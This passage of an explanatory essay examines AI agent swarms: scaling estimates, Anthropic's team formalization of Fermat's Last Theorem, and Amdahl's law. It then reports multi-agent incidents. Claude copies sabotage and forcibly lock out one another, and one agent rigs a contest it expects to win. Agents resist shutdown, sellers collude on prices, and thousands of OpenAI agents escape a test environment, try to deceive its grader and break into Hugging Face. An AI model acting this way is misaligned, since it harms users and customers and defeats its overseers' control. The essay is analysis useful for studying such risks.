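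The philosopher Toby Ord had already estimated these losses, in an analysis that *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes. Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore needed only about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they work at the same time, the swarm could finish in about half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

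If that rule held up to 10,000 agents, using that many would be equivalent to giving one agent 81 to 625 times as many tokens (3⁴ to 5⁴). So 88 hours of work by OpenAI's swarm would match between ten months and six years of work by one agent. That is far less than the century of work that the 10,000 agents could do between them in that time, but it is still an impressive gain. Ord had hoped that the losses would be greater, and thinks that swarms could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

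Ord and Naam both find that swarms mainly save time and have diminishing returns, but they differ on what that implies. If a problem would take one agent six years, getting the answer in four days matters, especially when the answer helps to build the next model. Speed is also part of the DeepMind team's standard for superintelligence, which sets a time limit.

Others expect the curve itself to change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, available effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide that effort and combine the results. This technology includes better ways of organising agents, which can therefore raise the limit. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* adds that most systems so far have needed little coordination. Some run several copies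 of a model on the same task, and others give agents separate tasks that cannot interfere with one another.

This is a good reason not to treat today's measurements as permanent, and Naam says that the returns may change. But it is a prediction, and for now the measurements support his view. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) argues more confidently that the frontier of AI already lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together. OpenAI's proof seems to support this claim.

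### The swarm or the model

The Navier–Stokes run cannot settle the disagreement because too many things changed at once. The agents ran on a new model that did better on OpenAI's tests than any earlier model, and the researchers switched them to a further-trained version partway through. The group that succeeded also had the Euler solution and a collection of insights from other groups. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a single agent or with 10,000 agents on an older model.

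Some evidence suggests that the model mattered more than the number of agents. Fewer than 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about two days, a remarkable result for a fairly small group. Anthropic found that moving its agents to a newer model helped more than doubling the old model's token budget did, so a much better model could plausibly help as much as adding a great many agents.

Other evidence suggests that the swarm mattered. At the average rate in the table, one agent would have needed about a century to write 130 billion tokens. Even if most of that work was wasted, no single agent could have done the rest in 88 hours. But this shows only that the swarm saved time. It is unknown whether one agent could have done the same, given the Euler solution and several years.

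To find out, researchers could compare 10,000 agents that exchange messages with 10,000 that don't, and with 100 that work for much longer. Each group would use the same model, the same starting material and 130 billion tokens. Running an older model as a swarm of 10,000 would show how much the new model contributed. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. Each comparison would need several runs to rule out luck. Starting with the Euler problem would probably be cheaper, because a run takes only 100 agents and two days.

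## Agent teams on Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has twice had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, first with dozens of agents in August 2026 and then with 1,000 in a run it described in November. OpenAI published no smaller run to compare with its Navier–Stokes swarm, but Anthropic's two runs give some idea of what a group gains from extra members and loses to coordination. The comparison is rough because the model and the starting material changed too.

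According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it in Lean, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Navier–Stokes proof.

Formalizing a proof in Lean is difficult because a journal proof skips steps that a specialist can fill in and relies on centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody has written in Lean. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a reviewer found a gap in the first version that took a year to repair. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024, with funding until 2029.

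Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If someone defined "positive" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of other formalizations in which only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly safe from this problem because its statement takes one line, and a separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement.

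### A shared tree of statements

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, but they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent in a project with thousands of lemmas always has incomplete information. If that information is also out of date, the agent may prove something that another has already proved.

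The effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia. It stores each statement separately from its proof. An agent trying to prove theorem A might see that A would follow from B and C. It can then post B and C as new statements and submit a proof of A that assumes both. Lean can check this proof immediately, before anyone has proved B or C. Other agents can work on B and C, or split them further, without reading the proof of A. Once both have proofs, the platform marks A as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so no later change to B can undermine the proof of A.

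Repeating this produces a tree that records which statements depend on which others. An agent looking for work can query the platform for unproved statements that are ready to work on, so it doesn't have to remember the project's history. Each statement also has a description in ordinary mathematical language, which agents can search before posting something new.

People who run a project on Prove2Me can also list milestones, each linked to one official Lean version of a lemma. Without an official version, two agents may formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, so neither can use the other's version.

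Keeping the proofs in separate files also saves computation. In an ordinary Lean project, a change to one file means recompiling every file that depends on it. Chen and colleagues say that other large swarms therefore send all their changes through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck. In one such project, a swarm of 30,000 agents formalized a combinatorics textbook in a week, writing 130,000 lines at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents wrote 151,000 lines from a different textbook in 13 days, using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. However, the six agents ran on newer models, and a flat subscription fee is not comparable with a price per token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of better models and better organisation in their cases.

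### Eleven days with dozens of agents

The successful run began in the early hours of 7 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports about 2,100 theorems on the second day, more than 10,000 on the sixth and about 29,500 at the end. The finished proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Lean's main library of mathematics, and the agents wrote about 6 billion tokens to produce it. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

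A proof that relies on a false statement is useless, so agents usually had other agents check a new statement before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a certain case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had worked on a proof.

Some agents finished their parts long before the results those parts relied on were proved. At about 10 pm on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the platform marked the rest of the chain as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

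The platform had checked each proof separately, so it could have missed circular reasoning. If the proof of theorem A relies on theorem B and the proof of B relies on A, both proofs can pass although neither theorem has been established. Over the next two days the team recompiled every proof and then built all of them as a single Lean project, which rules out such circularity.

Prove2Me reduced duplication but did not end it. About two weeks later, Anthropic asked its model Claude, on which all the agents ran, to assess the proof. By Claude's count, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The platform served as the group's memory only for the statements agents posted there. Another 533,000 or so small lemmas stayed inside individual files, and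 an agent that needed one often wrote it again.

### A thousand agents and a database

The second team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that ran on an early version of that model. Anthropic told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. It left the rest of the organisation to the agents, apart from sending the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

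For a shared store, the agents had a general-purpose database and Git, the system that programmers use to combine changes to the same files. A piece of work went through roughly these steps:

1. A helper claimed a task in the database, so that others could see somebody was working on it.
2. It wrote a proof in its own copy of the project and checked it with Lean.
3. It asked to merge the proof into the main version, where a grader checked it again.
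4. It logged the finished work in the database and left notes for the others.

With 1,000 agents, two may well try to claim the same task at the same time. A database can accept one claim and refuse the other, which is hard to do when the agents all edit one text file.

Martin reports that the main difficulty with larger teams was a shortage of hardware. One machine could run at most about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this but separated the agents' files, so they needed the database. The agents worked without internet access, and automatic systems monitored their actions.

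The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds this to 30 hours, and Imperatrice's *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (2026) also gives 30 hours for the 1,000-agent run.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early Claude Fable 5.2 |
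| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines in the proof | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Shared store | Prove2Me | database and Git |
| Human direction | occasional | none during the run |

The second team also had a considerable head start. Anthropic gave it ready-made statements of the theorem and 59 milestones, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved.

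DAPLab had concluded from the first run that the agents' environment matters as much as the model. The second run shows that a newer model can manage without a platform built for mathematics, though it still needed a shared store. The list of milestones partly replaced the tree used in August by showing the agents how to divide the work.

### Amdahl's law

Even a perfectly organised team can only speed up the part of a job that its members can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, expresses this as a formula. If a share *p* of the job can run in parallel and *n* agents divide that share equally, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

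1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Take a job that would keep one agent busy for 100 hours, of which 95 hours can run in parallel. A thousand agents get through those 95 hours in under six minutes, but the other five hours take as long as before. The speed-up is 19.6, and no number of agents can raise it above 20. The result is very sensitive to *p*:

| Agents | Speed-up if 95% can run in parallel | Speed-up if 99.9% can |
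|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 500 |
| No limit | 20 | 1,000 |

This helps explain why Kim and colleagues found that teams did badly at crafting objects in Minecraft, where most steps depend on the result of the previous step.

The formula also overestimates the speedup because it assumes coordination takes no time. Suppose that in the 100-hour job, the lead needs 36 seconds to read a report from each agent, and all other work stops in the meantime. Ten agents then finish in 14.6 hours and 100 agents in about 7. But 1,000 agents take 15.1 hours, longer than the team of ten, because the lead spends ten hours reading reports. This is a simple case of the coordination objection. A database helps because agents can look up most of what they need without taking up the lead's time.

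A proof's dependency graph sets a similar limit, although a proof does not divide neatly into a parallel part and a serial part. However many agents work on it, they cannot finish faster than the time needed for the longest chain of dependent steps. For example, if a proof has twelve independent lemmas that take an hour each, followed by three one-hour steps that each need the previous result, one agent needs 15 hours and twelve agents need four. Even 1,000 agents would need four hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 3.75 times.

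Prove2Me relies on the fact that proofs, unlike most work, can be done out of order. An agent can prove a theorem from lemmas that nobody has proved yet, as long as somebody has written them down. If all 15 statements in the example are written down at the start, 15 agents can prove them in one hour.

The work that remains serial is mostly finding the right statements. Nobody can split B into smaller lemmas until someone has split A and written down B. If B turns out to be false, agents working on the lemmas below it may have to start again. The second Fermat team began with 60 statements, so it could skip much of this sequence.

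### How much the extra agents helped

Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second team was about nine times as fast as the first. Amdahl's formula gives a team's speed-up over a single agent, so this ratio between two teams is not the speed-up in the formula. If the first team had 50 agents and 95% of the work could run in parallel, going from 50 agents to 1,000 would have made it only about a third faster. For the extra agents alone to make it nine times as fast, almost 99.9% of the work would have to run in parallel.

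That is possible for a proof with tens of thousands of lemmas, but the token totals suggest another explanation. The second team needed a third as many tokens as the first and wrote them about three times as fast, at about 70 million per hour compared with 23 million. Together, these differences account for the factor of nine.

The saving in tokens probably has little to do with the number of agents, since larger teams tend to write more. The better model and the head start are more likely causes. Shorter proofs must also have helped. Less copying explains only part of the difference in length, because without its copied and automatically generated lines the first proof would still have about 8 million, four times as many as the second.

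The faster writing could come from the extra agents, although Anthropic says the finished Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor. After allowing for that, a team at least ten times as large wrote only two to three times as fast. On average, each agent wrote less than a third as much per hour as in the first run. Perhaps many helpers were waiting for tasks or for Lean to finish, but this cannot be determined from the totals. With the same head start, 50 agents on the new model might have taken only two or three times as long as 1,000 did.

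### What held the teams together

Probably no agent in either Fermat run ever had the whole proof in view. The team's knowledge was in the shared store. In August, a few minutes after the platform had marked the theorem as proved, one agent still listed it as open because it was using an earlier copy of the platform's records. The group had finished the proof, and that agent only had to check the platform again to find out.

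This makes the difference between one agent and many smaller than it seems. At the second team's average rate, a single agent would have needed over three years to write 2 billion tokens. It would have forgotten most of its early work long before finishing, so it would have needed the same kind of store to build on that work.

The store also gave each team a consistent set of beliefs without voting. On Prove2Me, Lean checks that A follows from B and C, agents prove B and C, and the platform deduces A. List and Pettit's procedure has the same structure, but its members vote on the premises instead of proving them. A team on Prove2Me therefore cannot accept B and C while rejecting A. In this narrow respect, the August team came closer to being a group agent than OpenAI's swarm did, although people had chosen the team's goal.

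Programmers usually have only tests, rather than Lean, to check their work, and tests catch many mistakes but not all. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. That is a demanding test, but a compiler could pass it and still mistranslate some other program.

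Better coordination seems to help in programming as well. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor, which makes programming tools, had an older and a newer version of its agent swarm each build the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer swarm coordinated better and reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Where there are no good tests either, people or other agents usually review the work instead. The Fermat agents already depended on review to decide whether a statement was worth trying to prove, and the false lemma on the last day shows that one reviewer is sometimes not enough. If reviewers let a mistake into the store, the other agents will build on it as readily as on a correct result.

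Lean also made it unnecessary to trust the agents. To get credit for a lemma it had not proved, an agent would have had to get a false proof past the checker. A persuasive explanation might be enough to convince a human or agent reviewer, so the quality of the group's work would then depend on its members' honesty as well as their competence.

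## Copies of one model working against each other

Copies of one model can work against each other, even though they think alike and, in Bostrom's view, duplicates of a digital mind have well-aligned goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments that tested whether copies cooperate without the advantages of the Fermat teams, whose agents had one goal and relied on Lean to determine whether a proof was correct. Every agent in a group ran on the same Claude model. Some groups cooperated, but in others the copies sabotaged one another.

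### A joint search for software flaws

In the most successful experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent, the arbiter, decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, the researchers ran agents that could not communicate and told each one which part of the code to search.

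| Model | Flaws the swarm found | Flaws independent agents found | Flaws both found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 266 | 21 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 14 | 3 |

The Mythos Preview swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used 27 million tokens, while they used 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents, so the swarm looks three times as efficient. However, roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the projects' core code, and the independent agents were restricted to the core code. If we count only flaws in the core code, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. This figure slightly understates the swarm's efficiency, because the 27 million tokens include those it used to search elsewhere.

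The swarm's agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and searched wherever they expected to find the most. Communication probably helped with this, but an agent working alone could also have moved to more promising code if the researchers had let it. To separate the effects of communication and freedom to search, the researchers would need a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum. The swarm also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so there is a case for using both methods.

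Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. Building a program is harder to divide. The researchers had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files.

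Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical blog post about the experiments, argues that the agent had no real authority because it could not cancel anyone's work or control a budget. That may be part of the explanation, but the second Fermat team also had a lead, and that team had a list of milestones and a proof checker, which the game builders lacked.

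### Three copies, three languages

In another experiment, the researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Only one version could replace the original, and at first none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time.

Fights broke out consistently with every model. The copies quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. Some runs ended when one agent forcibly shut the others out. Other runs ended when all but one of the agents gave up, or when the agents agreed on a truce. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

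How a fight ended depended heavily on the model. About 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The 98% figure describes how fights ended, so it doesn't mean that Mythos 5 was peaceful. In some of its runs, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a model better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

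At most one of the three users could get what they had asked for. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes they left with the code, undid the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This is probably the best result available, because the people who gave the conflicting instructions could then decide which to follow.

In several runs, however, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by testing which version of the program ran best. In one, the Rust agent expected to win on the measures it had in mind, and it reminded itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and politely gave up their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the truce succeeded but two of the three users lost, and none of the three had agreed to the contest. No one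 had checked that performance was what the users cared about, either.

The Rust agent's proposal resembles the tactical vote in the discursive dilemma. The procedure seemed fair, but the agent had worked out who would win before proposing it. A scout bee would have no motive to choose a procedure for its outcome.

### How artificial was the fight?

The same blog post calls the experiment a stress test. The researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and full administrator rights, a combination that is rare in normal use. The results can therefore show how a conflict develops, but not how often conflicts start. The post also notes that Anthropic tested only Claude models and published no formal paper or code, so outsiders would find it hard to check the figures. The tests also predate Claude Fable 5.2, the model behind the second Fermat team.

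Security specialists interviewed for TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* were not very surprised by the result. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, said that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that a human developer in this position would have messaged a colleague. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had not given the agents a way to talk. But many of the agents eventually left one another notes in the shared files, so they could have done this before resorting to sabotage. Most of the people TechRadar interviewed work for companies that sell security products or services and have some interest in treating the experiment as a warning.

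Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months before the experiments, describes another case, this one unplanned, which the company found while monitoring its own use of the model. A faulty setup had started several agents on maths problems in the same workspace, where they shared files and a request limit. Many of them began shutting down the others and trying to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them.

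Competition for the same resources was enough to cause this fight, which is good evidence that such fights can happen without contradictory instructions. It doesn't suggest that they are common, since Anthropic observed only this one instance and describes such fights as rarer than other problems that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored.

### Weights, information and aims

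Copies of one model have the same weights, but they may have different information and aims. The three copies in the language experiment had different instructions, and at first they did not know about one another. A model's weights determine how it responds to what it reads, and what it reads includes its instructions. Two identical models therefore pursue different goals if one user asks for Rust and another asks for Go.

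Copies of a model can have different aims even when their instructions are identical. If several copies are told "maximise your own profit", each will try to enrich a different business.

Bostrom's point about duplicates therefore applies best to a mind whose goals are all built in. Copying a language model copies whatever values its training gave it, which may be why the copies apologised to one another so readily. But most of an agent's aims at any moment come from its instructions, so a copy given different instructions has different aims.

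### Copies that share an aim but not the facts

A group can also fail when its members want the same thing but know different facts. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists have long used with people. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, while the decisive facts are each known to only one agent. For example, all four might know that one house is cheaper and larger, but only one agent might know that its foundations are failing.

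Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, over 400 trials. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Agents in the groups either failed to mention what only they knew or did not press the point once the others seemed to agree.

In a test this small, an easy remedy is for every agent to post everything it knows in a shared store. Each could then decide as well as the single agent did. This doesn't work in a large project, because no agent can read everything. Somebody has to judge which facts the others need, and an agent may not realise that it holds the decisive one.

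Agents can also make the opposite mistake and trust a member that does not deserve it. In another test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the researchers did not warn the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The scouts were simple scripts, so the test measures how well a model judges its sources, not whether copies lie to one another.

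Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would help them resist liars but make them more likely to dismiss a lone member who has the decisive fact. People manage this trade-off partly through institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Still, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that a better model can tell the two situations apart to some extent.

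### Sellers that stop competing

In the pricing experiment, between three and eight copies of the model sold the same product. Each bought it for 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition should push the price down almost to cost.

Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit, charge 15, and share 100 customers equally. Each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 125. If one of them cuts its price to 14, it gets all 100 customers and makes 400. The others then have reason to undercut it in turn, until the price is barely above 10. All four would be better off if they agreed to stay at 15.

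When the agents had a private channel, one of them pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

The agreement in the private channel is clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge the same price, just above 10. How far the prices stayed above cost matters more than whether they matched, but Anthropic does not give that figure.

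The sellers acted as a group despite their separate instructions, which the three programmers could not do at first. This was possible because their aims overlapped. High prices benefited all of them at the customers' expense. It is less clear whether being copies of one model made any difference, since human sellers also form cartels and there was no comparison with agents running on different models.

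Training seems to matter as well. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses. Claude had lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels, which Anthropic attributed to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. If this is right, a model's tendency to collude depends on how it was trained rather than on sharing weights with the other sellers.

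### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies can also be too alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop could write about anything, yet several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

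A duplicate title is harmless, but in some situations this sameness wastes work. The researchers asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents all resorted to asking again and again, about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic had similar trouble with the team of agents that wrote a compiler. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, each of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

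The agents also did badly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Suppose two players get 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect. If the players are copies that always choose alike, these are the only possible results, so both should cooperate. Anthropic's agents could talk to one another and settled on a common strategy, but they all defected at the same time and lost most of the benefit. They could have cooperated easily if they had taken into account that they think alike.

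Shared blind spots also make copies worse at checking one another's work. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they are copies that all miss the same errors, one in ten does. Real copies would fall in between.

Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks AI companies underestimate this risk. Many arguments that a model is safe rely on evidence that it has no hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. But Anderson argues that many copies could go wrong at once without such a goal, if they all read the same misleading text or work in the same flawed environment. The agents that monitor a swarm should therefore run on a different model, preferably one from another company.

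Variety among the agents should help too. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than its own did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It also suggests that a central forum could let agents agree on rules, such as how often to send requests. A forum would probably have prevented the 2.4 million requests, but agents can also use communication to collude, as the sellers did when they fixed prices through their private channel.

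Anderson sees a similar difficulty in training. Agents that hold firmly to their own tasks are harder for a group to lead astray but more likely to fight over a shared program. Agents that defer easily avoid such fights, as the Go and TypeScript agents did when they gave up their tasks, but they may go along with a group that is doing something wrong, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

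## Agents that organised themselves without being told to

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found one another, set up a message board and formed an organisation that nobody had planned. They also left their test environment, tried to deceive the test's grader and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

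The most detailed account of how the agents worked together comes from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The average agent posted about 58 times, far fewer than the 270 messages per agent in the Navier–Stokes swarm, but many agents joined late or stopped early.

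### A request for help

Agents mostly sought each other out when they were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

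On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 was working on a task it would soon judge impossible. It noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software, and left a request for help there. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Like Wikipedia's editors, the agents were coordinating by stigmergy, which means responding to traces that others leave in a shared environment.

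Nobody told the agents to do this, but their training had prepared them for it. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same service since May. OpenAI found rare cases in training where one agent left a note, often as a memory aid, and another found it and realised other agents were there. Training then reinforced the habit, which OpenAI thinks grew out of exercises that let agents delegate work. The model behind most of the July agents had trained while an earlier board existed. OpenAI wiped that board in early July while repairing the service, before the people leading its response understood the board's purpose. The agents built another within days.

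The group therefore learned through two channels. The habit of looking for other agents was in the weights, so every copy of the model had it from the start. Individual agents' discoveries in July spread through the board.

### Delegation without much authority

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer decided to delegate and became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others.

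Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy". It was sprawling, but no single agent ever controlled most of it. The coordinator sent perhaps 20% of all assignments on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, which is still well below the share in a company, where nearly everyone's work can be traced back to the chief executive.

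The agents also developed rules. An agent could become the "owner" of a job, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to object to a plan. In one team, only agent B could change a certain shared file under the rules. When the file disappeared and B did not respond, agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D checked how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

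Other agents followed the rules less carefully. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and took their silence as consent. Some ignored requests to pause or overwrote work that was on hold, and the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". HOLD was only a request on this board, whereas the database in the second Fermat run could reject a second claim on the same task.

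Useful conventions did not always catch on at once. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but it never received a message. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

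False beliefs spread too. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but a published paper on the test led them to believe that the grader would also check how they had reached those answers. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the agents could have passed immediately. Instead, they spent days on a problem that did not exist. Unlike a scout bee, which can inspect a nest site for herself, an agent on the board could not easily inspect the grader. An agent also normally stopped running once it submitted an answer, so one that passed could not come back and tell the others.

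### Giving up a task for the group

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. So the coordinator had several long-running agents recruit members that had little computing budget left or that expected to fail because they had already seen the answer to their task.

The recruiters could be persistent. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to keep its word because the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote in its reasoning that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness was a reason to go ahead. It apparently went ahead. An agent with a very large budget left also gave in: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

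The agents' reasoning would make sense if their numbers were right, but the numbers were badly wrong. If an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, it would expect the group to gain three passes and lose 0.02 of a pass. But an agent that had seen its answer could have submitted it and passed, so it was giving up a nearly certain success. The others in the same position gained nothing, since they could have passed too.

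The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting it, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

Observers can easily read too much into the word "sacrifice". Rao argues in *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, that observers start with a real resemblance, such as an agent that uses up its run to help others, and then fill in the rest of a human story, including loyalty and death. The agents' own vocabulary encourages this. Their words clearly affected what other agents did, but this doesn't show that the agents felt anything like human solidarity.

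### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. By early that day, all eleven agents that their analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. Activity on the board had fallen considerably before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

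This is weak evidence that the group depended on its coordinators. Many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, so activity would have fallen anyway, and the attack had not found the information about the grader that most of the agents wanted. A new coordinator was also working on 13 July, and later agents rediscovered the board and adopted its practice of signing messages. According to OpenAI, agents continued to break into its own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to start shutting down the tests.

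The group probably depended more on the board than on any one coordinator. The founder could hand over to a successor because its notes were on the board. The Fermat teams relied on their shared stores in the same way.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

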